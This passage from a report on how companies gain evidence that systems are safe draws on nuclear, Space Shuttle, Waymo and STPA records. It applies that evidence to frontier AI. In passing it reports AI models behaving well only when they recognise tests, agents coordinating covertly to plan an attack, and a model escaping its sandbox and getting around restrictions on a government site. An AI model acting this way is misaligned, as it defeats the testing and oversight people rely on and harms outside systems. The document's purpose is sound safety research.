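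Their argument is strongest for the extreme reliability in their title. A company that can tolerate one failure in 10,000 tasks needs only 30,000 tasks without a failure as evidence, which may take an AI agent a few days. British nuclear guidelines at the time never let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to give the plant other protection. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes similar caution in IEC 61508, an industrial standard that recommends statistical tests for the most critical software but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability with them.

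### What analysis adds

Suppose a hazard analysis leaves a company 90 per cent confident that its AI agent does not have a particular fault, such as deleting the wrong files when two jobs share a folder. Suppose also that the fault, if present, causes an average of one failure per 10,000 tasks.

If analysts are justifiably 90 per cent confident that each of 1,000 agents is free of the fault, 100 of the agents have it. After 10,000 tasks each, about 37 of the faulty agents will have had no failure, by luck, and all 900 sound agents will also have clean records. So 37 of the 937 agents with clean records are faulty, and the chance that any one of them has the fault has fallen from 10 per cent to about 3.9 per cent. After 50,000 clean tasks it is about 0.07 per cent. This way of combining a starting belief with new evidence is called Bayesian inference, which Littlewood and Strigini also used.

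The analysis reduces the testing needed. A company that started with a 50 per cent chance of the fault would need about 29,400 clean tasks to bring that chance down to 5 per cent, while one that started at 10 per cent would need about 7,500.

Analysts can save much more testing if they work out when the fault would appear. Suppose two jobs share a folder in one task out of 1,000, and a faulty agent deletes the wrong files in one out of ten of those cases. Testers can create that situation directly. By the rule of three, 30 clean tests of it give the same upper bound on the failure rate as 30,000 clean ordinary tasks. Analysts don't have to put a number on their confidence in the analysis, so even Leveson, who rejects probabilities for new kinds of failure, could use this method.

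### If the starting confidence was unjustified

The analysts may have been too confident, or wrong about how often the fault causes a failure. The table shows how much either error would matter.

| Clean tasks | Chance of the fault, starting at 10 per cent | The same fault, starting at 50 per cent | Starting at 10 per cent, but the fault causes a failure only once in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
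| 0 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 27% | 9.9% |
| 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 9.6% |

If the right starting figure was 50 per cent, then after 10,000 tasks the company thinks the chance of a fault is about one in 25 when it is really more than one in four. After 50,000 tasks, the true figure is still about nine times the company's, but both are below 1 per cent. Enough data can make up for a poor analysis when the fault causes failures fairly often.

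For the rarer fault, 50,000 clean tasks barely change a company's estimate. A company that started at 10 per cent ends at 9.6 per cent, and one that should have started at 50 per cent should have ended at about 49 per cent. A company's judgement about a rare disaster therefore rests almost entirely on its analysis, which can contain errors. Managers may easily think that 50,000 clean tasks have confirmed the analysis, although those tasks barely test it.

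The Bayesian calculation covers only the fault that the analysts had in mind, but operating data also reflect causes of failure that nobody has imagined. By the rule of three, 50,000 tasks without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent fails less than about once in 17,000 tasks from all causes together. Covering unforeseen causes is the best reason to want operating experience even after a very good analysis, but the bound applies only to the kinds of task that the agent has done.

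### When the company replaces the system

A company that replaces a system usually believes the new one is better and would like to use the old one's record as evidence for the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much support the old record gives. It considers systems such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, where the new version does the same job in the same plant.

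They calculate the worst failure rate that fits what an assessor knows. Suppose the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails in no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case estimate is that the new system fails in 11 per cent of demands, because it might fail every time if either belief is wrong. Tests without a failure soon rule out such a high rate, and the estimate falls to about one in 200 after ten tests and about one in 1,000 after a thousand.

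Further clean tests can't push the worst-case estimate below one in 1,000, because the assessor knows only that the old system was at least that good and that the new one is probably no worse. The method allows for the possibility that neither is any better. Littlewood and colleagues accept that this is too cautious to be useful. If the assessor can also justify a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 clean tests bring the worst-case estimate down to about one in 27,000. So the old system's record is much more useful if people have studied that system closely enough to say how good it might be.

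In their most important result, Littlewood and colleagues prove that an assessor who is certain a new system is better than the old one can still be too optimistic by treating it as if it were the old one. This seems cautious: the assessor starts from the old system's range of possible failure rates and updates that range with failure-free tests of the new system. The old record leaves some chance that the old system was very bad, and a very bad system would soon fail the tests. But the improvement may have turned a very bad system into a moderately bad one, which is more likely to pass, so passing is weaker evidence than the assessor assumes.

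The difference grows when the assessor is less than certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about one in 1,000. After 100,000 clean tests of the new system, the shortcut gives an estimate of about one in 100,000. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the worst-case estimate is about one in 25,500. At 90 per cent, it is about one in 7,400, nearly 14 times the shortcut's figure.

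These figures help explain why it is valuable to keep a design stable. When a change is small, it is easier to justify high confidence that the new version is no worse. AI developers might struggle to justify even 90 per cent confidence. A new model may be better at most tasks and still be more likely to try to get around a safeguard, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. It may also get harder tasks and more powerful tools, whereas Littlewood and colleagues assume that the job stays the same.

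They suggest that the same mathematics applies when a company moves an existing system to a setting the company believes is no more demanding. Engineers did this when they reused Ariane 4's guidance unit on Ariane 5, where it failed. A company that gives an existing model access to new tools makes a similar assumption.

### When a model can recognise a test

Littlewood and Strigini stress that test inputs have to represent the inputs a program will get in service. This is already difficult with ordinary software, but an aircraft landing program will respond to the same input in the same way in a test as in a real approach. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a model may respond to the same input differently in service.

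Suppose a model would misbehave in one real task out of 10,000, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, it misbehaves in one test in 100,000. The company then needs 300,000 clean tests to get the same evidence that 30,000 would otherwise have given. In the earlier example, 50,000 clean tests would leave a 6.3 per cent chance that the model has the fault, instead of 0.07 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many tests the company runs.

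The company doesn't know how many tests the model recognises as tests, so it cannot simply correct for the effect, but it can make the tests more realistic. Reducing the share that the model recognises from nine in ten to one in two increases the number of unrecognised tests as much as running five times as many tests would.

Records from real use only partly solve the problem, because a model that misbehaves only when it has a rare opportunity would also have a clean record in ordinary work. Analysis can help if it leads the company to rely on something other than the model's good behaviour. For example, a timer that pauses an agent after an unanswered alert works the same way in a drill as in an emergency, so clean tests of the timer count fully as evidence of how it will work in an emergency.

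### What driverless cars have shown so far

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes enough data to show what a large operating record can establish. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in late September the company expressed its results as a number of crashes avoided for the first time. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

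Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95 per cent lower, with about three where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts every such crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

The company made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with federal regulators, and other researchers can repeat them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

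The injury comparison depends partly on an adjustment for human crashes that nobody reports to the police, which Waymo estimates are 32 per cent of human crashes with injuries. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The airbag figures don't use this adjustment. Comparing Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars, may also make Waymo look safer. But in a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, covering 25 million miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

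The data therefore show that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. This result may not hold in other conditions, because the comparison leaves out motorways and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' use of urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

The record is also too short to show how Waymo compares with human drivers on deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's rate was lower, and a single death would reduce that confidence considerably. Waymo says it does not have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, and it reports them only as part of the serious crash category.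 A large fall in that category could come almost entirely from fewer non-fatal injuries.

The safer Waymo's cars are, the fewer miles it will need to show that they reduce deaths. If they cut deaths by 80 per cent, about 600 million miles would probably be enough. If they cut deaths by only 20 per cent, Waymo would need the 11 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's table. Its cars had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March, and it is adding about 50 million every three months. At that pace it would reach 600 million miles in early 2028, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

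Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's view that Kalra and Paddock are right if miles without an accident are the only evidence. Waymo has other evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This supports the idea that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers now cause. It cannot show whether the cars would cause new kinds of fatal crash, since all the reconstructed crashes began with human drivers. According to *Communications of the ACM*, a safety case for driverless cars also has to cover rare situations, deliberate tests with faulty components and the realism of the test conditions.

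Waymo's record also combines many versions of its software. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison, and it relies on a safety case to decide whether each new version is ready. The total is good evidence that Waymo's way of developing and approving software has worked so far, but weaker evidence about the version now on the road. Suppose an update introduced a fault that killed someone once in 100 million miles. If the cars were otherwise only as safe as an average human driver, the fault would roughly double their death rate. With every car running the update, the first death from the fault would take about six months on average, and Waymo might have replaced the software by then.

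## How well analyses made before operation have predicted failures

When a disaster is too rare for operating data to rule out, a company has to rely mainly on analysis. Leveson and Downer disagree about how much an analysis is likely to miss, and the best evidence is how well earlier analyses predicted failures. Analysis can replace some operating experience if analysts have found most of what later went wrong, but if they have often missed it, a company that has only an analysis has weak grounds for believing its system is safe.

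Analysts can identify a hazard without being able to estimate how often it will cause a loss. A company can design a safeguard once someone has identified the hazard, but it needs at least a rough estimate of how often losses will occur to decide whether a system is safe enough to use.

### Reactor accidents

In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), the first modern and fully detailed probabilistic risk assessment. WASH-1400 estimated that a commercial reactor in the United States would suffer a core melt, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and melts, once in 20,000 years of operation.

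*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compared this forecast with the accident record. In about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, three accidents had melted reactor cores: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). That is one accident in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the forecast rate.

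Three accidents are too few to show how wrong the forecast was. If it had been right, there would still have been about a 4 per cent chance of three or more accidents. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate was between one in 1,700 and one in 24,000, a range that just includes the forecast.

The result also depends on how people count meltdowns. Counting each melted core separately gives five, or one per 3,000 reactor-years, but a single tsunami caused the three at Fukushima. Benjamin and colleagues point out that the first two accidents came within 4,000 reactor-years, which would make the rate ten times the forecast. However, a count that stops soon after an accident tends to exaggerate the rate. The forecast also covered American reactors, while Chernobyl's was a Soviet design.

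The analysts had foreseen some of what happened at Three Mile Island. They had estimated the chance that a reactor would not get its emergency cooling water, but had not allowed for control-room instruments that left operators unable to tell what was wrong. When a valve stuck open and water escaped, the operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

At Chernobyl the operators made errors of commission, which are harmful actions as opposed to failures to take necessary ones. Risk analyses did not then cover such errors. Analysts using STPA would at least have considered them, because the method has analysts ask questions about each command.

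Benjamin and colleagues class the Fukushima accident as a known risk, because engineers had known for decades that a reactor could melt if it lost all power, and tsunamis were a familiar danger in Japan. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The tsunami, which was too high for the plant's defences, then knocked out most of the backup power needed to cool the reactors. Benjamin and colleagues accept that others think people had underestimated the risk, and that a single accident cannot show whether the estimate was wrong or the plant was unlucky.

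If we count only Fukushima, known risks have caused one core melt in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the forecast. This is weak support for the forecast, because one accident is consistent with any rate from about one in 2,700 reactor-years to one in 600,000. Benjamin and colleagues also sorted the accidents into known and unknown risks only after they had happened. People who live near a reactor are also exposed to the causes of meltdown that the analysts left out.

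### The Space Shuttle

When the Space Shuttle first flew in 1981, NASA assured the public that it was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman drew attention to this gap during the inquiry into the loss of Challenger in 1986, as a former spacecraft test engineer recounts in *Reflections on safety*. Columbia was lost in 2003, and the programme ended with two Shuttles lost in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

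The Shuttle programme lost two vehicles in 135 flights, which is enough to reject the managers' figure. If that figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million, compared with about 39 per cent on the engineers' figure. The engineers were therefore roughly right about the programme as a whole, although two losses are consistent with any average rate from about one loss in 19 flights to one in 560.

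NASA's managers did not base their figure on a careful risk assessment. Early numerical analyses at the agency had given a very small probability of mission success (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001). According to *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a NASA paper, the agency then stopped the analyses to avoid alarming the public. The early estimates may have been too low, since astronauts landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. But without such analyses, NASA had little to check its managers' confidence against.

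Experience with other rockets would have given an estimate much closer to the truth than the managers' figure. A range safety officer studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's boosters, and found that 121 had failed, or about one in 24. Failures are most common in new rockets, so one in 50 might have been fairer for mature ones. Formal forecasts for the Shuttle varied widely. Benjamin and colleagues show one of between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, another of one in 35, and a limited 1998 assessment of one in 234.

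NASA later used 30 years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous the early shuttle flights had been. According to Benjamin and colleagues, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) put the risk of the first flight at one in 12. The space history website collectSPACE reports NASA's estimate as one in nine for each of the first nine flights and one in ten for each of the next 16. By either account, even the engineers had been far too optimistic about the early flights.

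These later estimates are uncertain too. At the rates in the news report, NASA had about a 7 per cent chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss, so either NASA was lucky or those rates are too high.

Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. One was the O-rings, rubber seals in the booster joints. Hot gas had damaged them on earlier flights, and NASA treated the safe return of those flights as evidence that the damage was acceptable. Feynman argued that the damage was a warning, because the designers had not expected any. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because of the cold. NASA's managers objected until Thiokol's managers approved the launch. The cold made the seals too stiff to hold back the hot gas.

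Analysts had also recognized the danger that destroyed the Space Shuttle Columbia in 2003. In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck assessed the risks to the tiles that protect a Shuttle from the heat of re-entry. They divided the tiles into zones by how likely and how serious damage would be, so that NASA could concentrate on the most dangerous zones. They identified debris, including insulation from the external fuel tank, as a major risk. During Columbia's last launch, a piece of that insulation made a hole in the wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry.

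The foam hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing rather than the tiles that Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had studied, so their analysis did not describe the exact accident. But it gave NASA good reason to worry about falling insulation. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon when it applied the foam, and debris then hit the Shuttle much more often. Benjamin and colleagues report that this raised the total risk of losing a crew by about 80 per cent. NASA could have learned from the tile study to check how such a change would affect debris, but only if somebody had consulted the study at the time.

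### Allowing for causes that nobody has listed

Benjamin and colleagues studied how much engineers should add to a calculated risk to cover causes they have missed or underestimated. For the Shuttle, they took NASA's later model and removed what the agency had learned from its two accidents. They concluded that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment could have shown at the time. The estimate is partly guesswork because nobody did such an assessment, and analysts doing one might have taken the damaged O-rings more seriously than NASA's managers did.

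The research also covered uncrewed rockets. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide failed, or about one in 11. The initial risk from all causes was about ten times the risk from known causes for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, and about three times for the American Atlas. Delta had almost no initial risk beyond the known causes because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches.

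The Delta result supports Downer's view that designers gain a lot by staying close to a proven design. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, because Benjamin and colleagues inferred the rocket ratios from how failure rates fell over time, not from actual predictions. The chance of failure typically halved after about 40 flights as engineers found and removed the causes.

From these cases they derived a guide to how much risk to add. The table gives its main categories.

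| Situation | Amount to add, as a multiple of the calculated risk |
|---|---|
| The same or an equivalent system has completed at least 125 flights or other cycles of use, and its risk has levelled off | 0 |
| A new system with little new technology, little time pressure and managers who put safety first | About 1 |
| New technology, significant time pressure and managers who give cost or schedule at least as much weight as safety | About 4 |
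| Technology well beyond what the organisation understands, with extreme time pressure | Up to 9 |

An engineer who calculated a risk of one in 1,000 for a system in the third row would add four times that risk and plan for one in 200. Many frontier AI developers would probably belong in the third or fourth row. But they usually have no calculated risk to start from, and most of the data behind the guide come from spaceflight.

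### Trials of hazard analysis methods

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, compared methods for finding hazards in the digital controls of nuclear plants after its members said that traditional methods worked less well on this equipment than they wanted. It judged FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and other methods on how comprehensive, practical and cost-effective they were.

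Ray Torok, who managed the project, described the results to the NRC's advisers in September 2013 (NRC transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2013). He said that analysts who start from individual parts, as in an FMEA, spend much of their time on failures that do not affect the plant's safety, but that they can concentrate on the parts that matter if they first work down from the accidents they want to prevent. He guessed that this might reduce an FMEA of 1,000 pages to 100. EPRI did not name one method as the best and suggested combining established methods.

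At the same meeting, its chairman, Charles Brown, recalled testing software for months on equipment that closely copied a ship's. Small errors still turned up over the following months and years, and Brown had never seen software delivered without any. Yet the systems worked satisfactorily. Torok's explanation was that engineers can make a plant safe despite faulty software if other parts of the design catch the faults. That explanation supports STPA's focus on the whole system, but neither tests nor analysis had found all the errors beforehand.

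John Thomas, who helped to develop STPA, was a member of EPRI's team and later led a trial for the NRC. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, in which about 60 of the regulator's staff were taught the method in seminars and workshops. It reports that the staff used STPA to find real control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. But no comparison group analysed the same systems with another method and the same amount of help, so the trial cannot show how much of the success was due to STPA.

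The NRC staff saw STPA as a useful addition to their existing reviews. But they had doubts about relying on it when the case for a system's safety depended mainly on the claim that the analysts had found every significant hazard. They did not know how much the result depended on the analysts' skill, and the NRC had no criteria for judging whether an STPA was good enough.

Other comparisons favour STPA. At the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, analysts used it on a backup cooling system and found every hazard scenario that earlier analysts had found with several methods. Lecture slides by Kim describe an analysis of the US missile defence system, which had already been through the standard hazard analyses. Two people spent three months on it and found so many flaws that the government delayed deployment by six months to correct them. These cases are good evidence that STPA can find hazards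 other analysts have missed. But a fresh team with a different method often finds something new, so a fair comparison would also give the older methods a second attempt.

In Google's pilot, two part-time engineers applied STPA to the company's software services for five months. According to Mylius, the engineers identified defects and judged that doing the analysis in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

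An outage in 2021 shows the kind of problem Google hoped to find. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) describes a program that reduced a service's share of computing resources if the service seemed to need less. The program received incorrect data about an important service and calculated a share that was far too small. The system waited several weeks before making the reduction so that somebody could intervene, but it never notified anyone, and the reduction caused a significant outage. Engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated each share and much less to where its data came from.

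Falzone and Sloss write that Google has since found hundreds of dangerous scenarios and dealt with them before they caused outages. Each analysis took only some engineer-weeks of work. They do not say how many of these scenarios would have happened or how many outages the analyses failed to predict. The pilot's result also relies on hindsight, because a defect is easier to recognise once it has caused an incident. Google's experience therefore shows that the method is useful and takes little work, but not how often it predicts failures.

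STPA can also produce poor results. Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a government project in which talented engineers had spent several years applying the method to an important information system, with disappointing results. Thomas and Young scored the work from 0 to 3 on the requirements of the 2025 SAE standard. Of 70 items, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2, none scored 3 and two did not apply. The comparison is a little harsh because the standard did not exist for much of the project. The team had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no plan for checking its work.

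Thomas and Young conclude that the team used STPA's vocabulary without doing most of the analysis. They contrast this with the US Air Force, which took one to two weeks to apply STPA before a flight test of an aircraft flown by AI. Their explanation is plausible, and Google also found it very hard to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop. But if supporters credit every success to the method and blame every failure on the team, no result can count against STPA. Companies need to know how well STPA works when their own teams apply it.

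### Different teams and the same problem

In the 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised exercises in which teams from several countries estimated the reliability of the same nuclear plant systems. Their estimates varied widely, partly because the teams modelled the systems differently. When estimates differ this much, most of them must be wrong. Such exercises show how much a result depends on the analysts, but not which team was right, because the failures are too rare to count.

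The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway, avoided this difficulty by studying human error in a simulator. According to the NRC, which supported the study along with EPRI and the Swiss nuclear regulator, teams of analysts used different methods to predict how operators would handle simulated accidents. A separate group of experts then compared the predictions with how real control-room crews performed in the simulator.

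American researchers carried out a similar study, which *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes together with the Halden one. They gave most of the methods to two teams each, which helped them separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it. Teams using the same method could reach different estimates. Both studies tested predictions about accidents that the organisers had already chosen, so they provide little evidence about how well analysts discover hazards for themselves.

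Failure probabilities are even harder to estimate for software than for hardware. EPRI found that there is no generally accepted way to do so for digital systems, because engineers base hardware estimates on records of how the hardware ages, and software does not age. The same difficulty applies to frontier AI models.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Some predicted probabilities of failure are too low for any record to confirm. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that readers should not take such figures at face value. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The real chance also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed, a point similar to Bloomfield and Rushby's warning about confidence in safety cases.

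Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the risk of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The second part of the sum is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the first part adds only about one in a billion. The total risk is therefore just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

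Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the underlying theory, in the model of the particular problem and in the calculations. As an example of the last kind, a standard search program in Java contained an error for nine years before anyone found it, because the error appeared only with very large lists. WASH-1400's failure to allow for misleading instruments was a mistake in the model, so more careful arithmetic would not have corrected it.

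If an analysis that puts a risk at one in a billion is flawed, the real risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Ord and colleagues accept that with ordinary risks, a flaw might just as easily mean that the real risk is lower.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no evidence could ever be good enough. One reply is that a second, independent argument reduces this risk. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. As with backup parts, the gain is much smaller if the two arguments share flaws, which is likely when the people who made them have the same training.

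The hardest figure to justify is the risk if the argument is flawed. If that were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total in the example would be only about two in a billion. This matters for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could create a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. But a mistake in the argument would not make a disaster likely, so this criticism does not show that the collider was dangerous.

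The formula would have been more useful for the Shuttle, because the failure rate of other rockets was a reasonable estimate of the risk if the managers were wrong. Someone who thought the managers had an even chance of being right, and expected one failure in 25 flights if they were wrong, would have estimated the risk at about one in 50. That estimate required no detailed knowledge of the Shuttle and is close to its final record of one failure in 67.5 flights.

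### How the two abilities compare

Analysts have a better record of naming hazards than of estimating how often those hazards cause losses. Before Challenger, Columbia and Fukushima, someone had identified the main danger. WASH-1400 had identified part of the danger at Three Mile Island. Of these five accidents, only Chernobyl fell largely outside the analyses of its time. But people did not act on the warnings well enough to prevent the accidents.

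Checking only whether analysts predicted the accidents that happened makes them seem better than they are, because a long enough list of hazards will include almost any accident. Nobody has counted the warnings from the same years that were not followed by failures. NASA's early Shuttle analysts used methods such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which helped them find many risks but made it hard to tell which were the most serious. A manager who receives hundreds of warnings without a reliable ranking may easily neglect the most serious ones.

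However, a warning can be useful without describing the exact accident. When an explosion crippled Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon in 1970, NASA's flight controllers had never practised that sequence of events. But George Low, a former manager of the Apollo spacecraft project, explains in the National Academy of Engineering's *Nuclear Power Reliability and Safety in Comparison to Other Major Technological Systems* (1980) that the controllers had simulated every element of the return. They combined what they had practised into a rescue plan, and the crew survived.

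Estimates of frequency have ranged from fairly good to useless. The Shuttle managers' estimate was about 1,500 times too low. WASH-1400, which drew on records of component failures, was too low by a factor of perhaps four, a respectable result for such a rare event. Estimates based on related experience have done best. AI developers have little such experience for the worst losses, so they should have the least confidence in their estimates of those losses.

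Hazard analysis of frontier AI has had one partial success. In September 2025, Mylius listed 18 hazards for an AI agent working inside a company, including the creation of unauthorised communication channels. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents turned an internal server into a message board and used it to plan an attack. Mylius had mainly imagined secret connections to outside services and did not predict that about 1,200 agents would find one another during a test. The list also didn't include the likelihood of each hazard. But a company that had taken the hazard seriously would have had reason to watch for messages between its agents.

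A single correct prediction, picked out after the failure, is weak evidence that analysts can predict failures. Developers could get better evidence by finalizing a list of hazards before each release and then counting the later incidents that were on the list, the incidents that were not, and the listed hazards that never occurred.

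## How the pace of AI progress changes the choice

It takes time to check which predicted failures came true, or to find out why an accident happened, and an AI developer may replace the model before anyone finishes. The value of operating experience therefore depends partly on how quickly developers can act on it. If they can correct a fault before a substantially different model arrives, they can learn from incidents much as aircraft manufacturers did. Otherwise, they have to find the fault before it causes an incident or slow down development.

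### Learning time and replacement time

Learning time is the time from an incident to its correction, including noticing the incident, investigating it, changing something and checking that the change works. Replacement time is how long a model lasts before a substantially different one replaces it. If an investigation takes 12 months and a company introduces a substantially different model every 3 months, the company will have introduced four newer models by the time it has the findings.

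A late finding can still help if the fault carries over from one model to the next. For example, if a fault would persist through six successors, a finding that arrives with the fourth can still improve the fifth and sixth. Aircraft manufacturers could spend years on an investigation because designs changed slowly enough to keep old lessons relevant for decades.

The table compares some real intervals with a replacement time of three months.

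| Case | Interval | Length | Models late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loy-Lange explosion | Explosion to the CSB's full report | 5 years | 20 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Grounding to return to service | 21 months | 7 |
| Anthropic's visa applications | First application to discovery | About 4 months | 1 |
| Breach of Hugging Face | End of the attack to METR's findings | About 6 weeks | 0 |
| Escape of an OpenAI model in September 2026 | Escape to resumed training | 11 days | 0 |

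Investigators of AI incidents can work quickly because models leave detailed written records and there is no wreckage to find. But METR's six-week investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. Slow discovery can also use up most of the available time. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, and that the authorities did not hear about it until September.

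The replacement time may be shorter than three months. In 2026, OpenAI went from an unreleased model to a planned successor in less than six weeks. Its model Astra was still unreleased on August 18. By September 11, OpenAI had launched it as GPT-6 Astra (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On September 28, the company announced that it was holding back another version, GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

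Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the new version had become more persistent in completing tasks and "didn't quite meet the bar". A finding about how easily the older version gave up might therefore not have applied to the newer one, although a new version number does not always mean a substantially different model. The change was relevant to safety because persistence had already led OpenAI's long-running model to break out of its sandbox.

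### How fast AI is improving

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that AI efficiency doubles every six to eight months. At that rate, a developer a year from now could match today's performance with roughly a quarter to a third of the computing power. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one estimate concerns the computing power needed for training and another is based on the prices of open models.

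Progress may also be speeding up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he can see internal evidence that outsiders cannot, but he also has a commercial interest in how people view its models.

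Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even without more computing power. One obstacle it identifies is that limited computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once. Another is that training each new generation could take months, which would set a minimum time between generations, though better algorithms could shorten it.

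Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect slower progress. Larger projects take longer to complete, and investors facing uncertain returns will probably want to see how one product performs before they pay for a much bigger one. This forecast was made before the acceleration Amodei describes, but the two are compatible, because computing power could grow more slowly while human or AI researchers make better use of it.

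AI's capabilities and its adoption in the wider economy advance at different rates. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models how bottlenecks limit AI's effect on research. For example, if clinical trials took half the time needed to develop a new drug and AI made the rest of the work instantaneous, development would be only twice as fast.

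Sales give a rough idea of how quickly customers are adopting AI. OpenAI's revenue rose by 18 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to a Chinese news report by Liu (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. At that rate, revenue would double in just over a year, whereas AI's efficiency doubles in six to eight months according to the estimates above. But Anthropic's revenue grew much faster, so sales do not show that adoption is slow everywhere.

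### Which pace matters for which hazard

A company has to match its learning time to whatever makes a particular hazard grow.

| Hazard | What makes it grow | When learning from incidents can work |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes a test and attacks outside systems | The abilities of models inside the company | If the company corrects the fault before it trains or tests a stronger model |
| Automated AI research outruns the people supervising it | The abilities of models and how much research they do | If people keep enough control to halt the research while they investigate |
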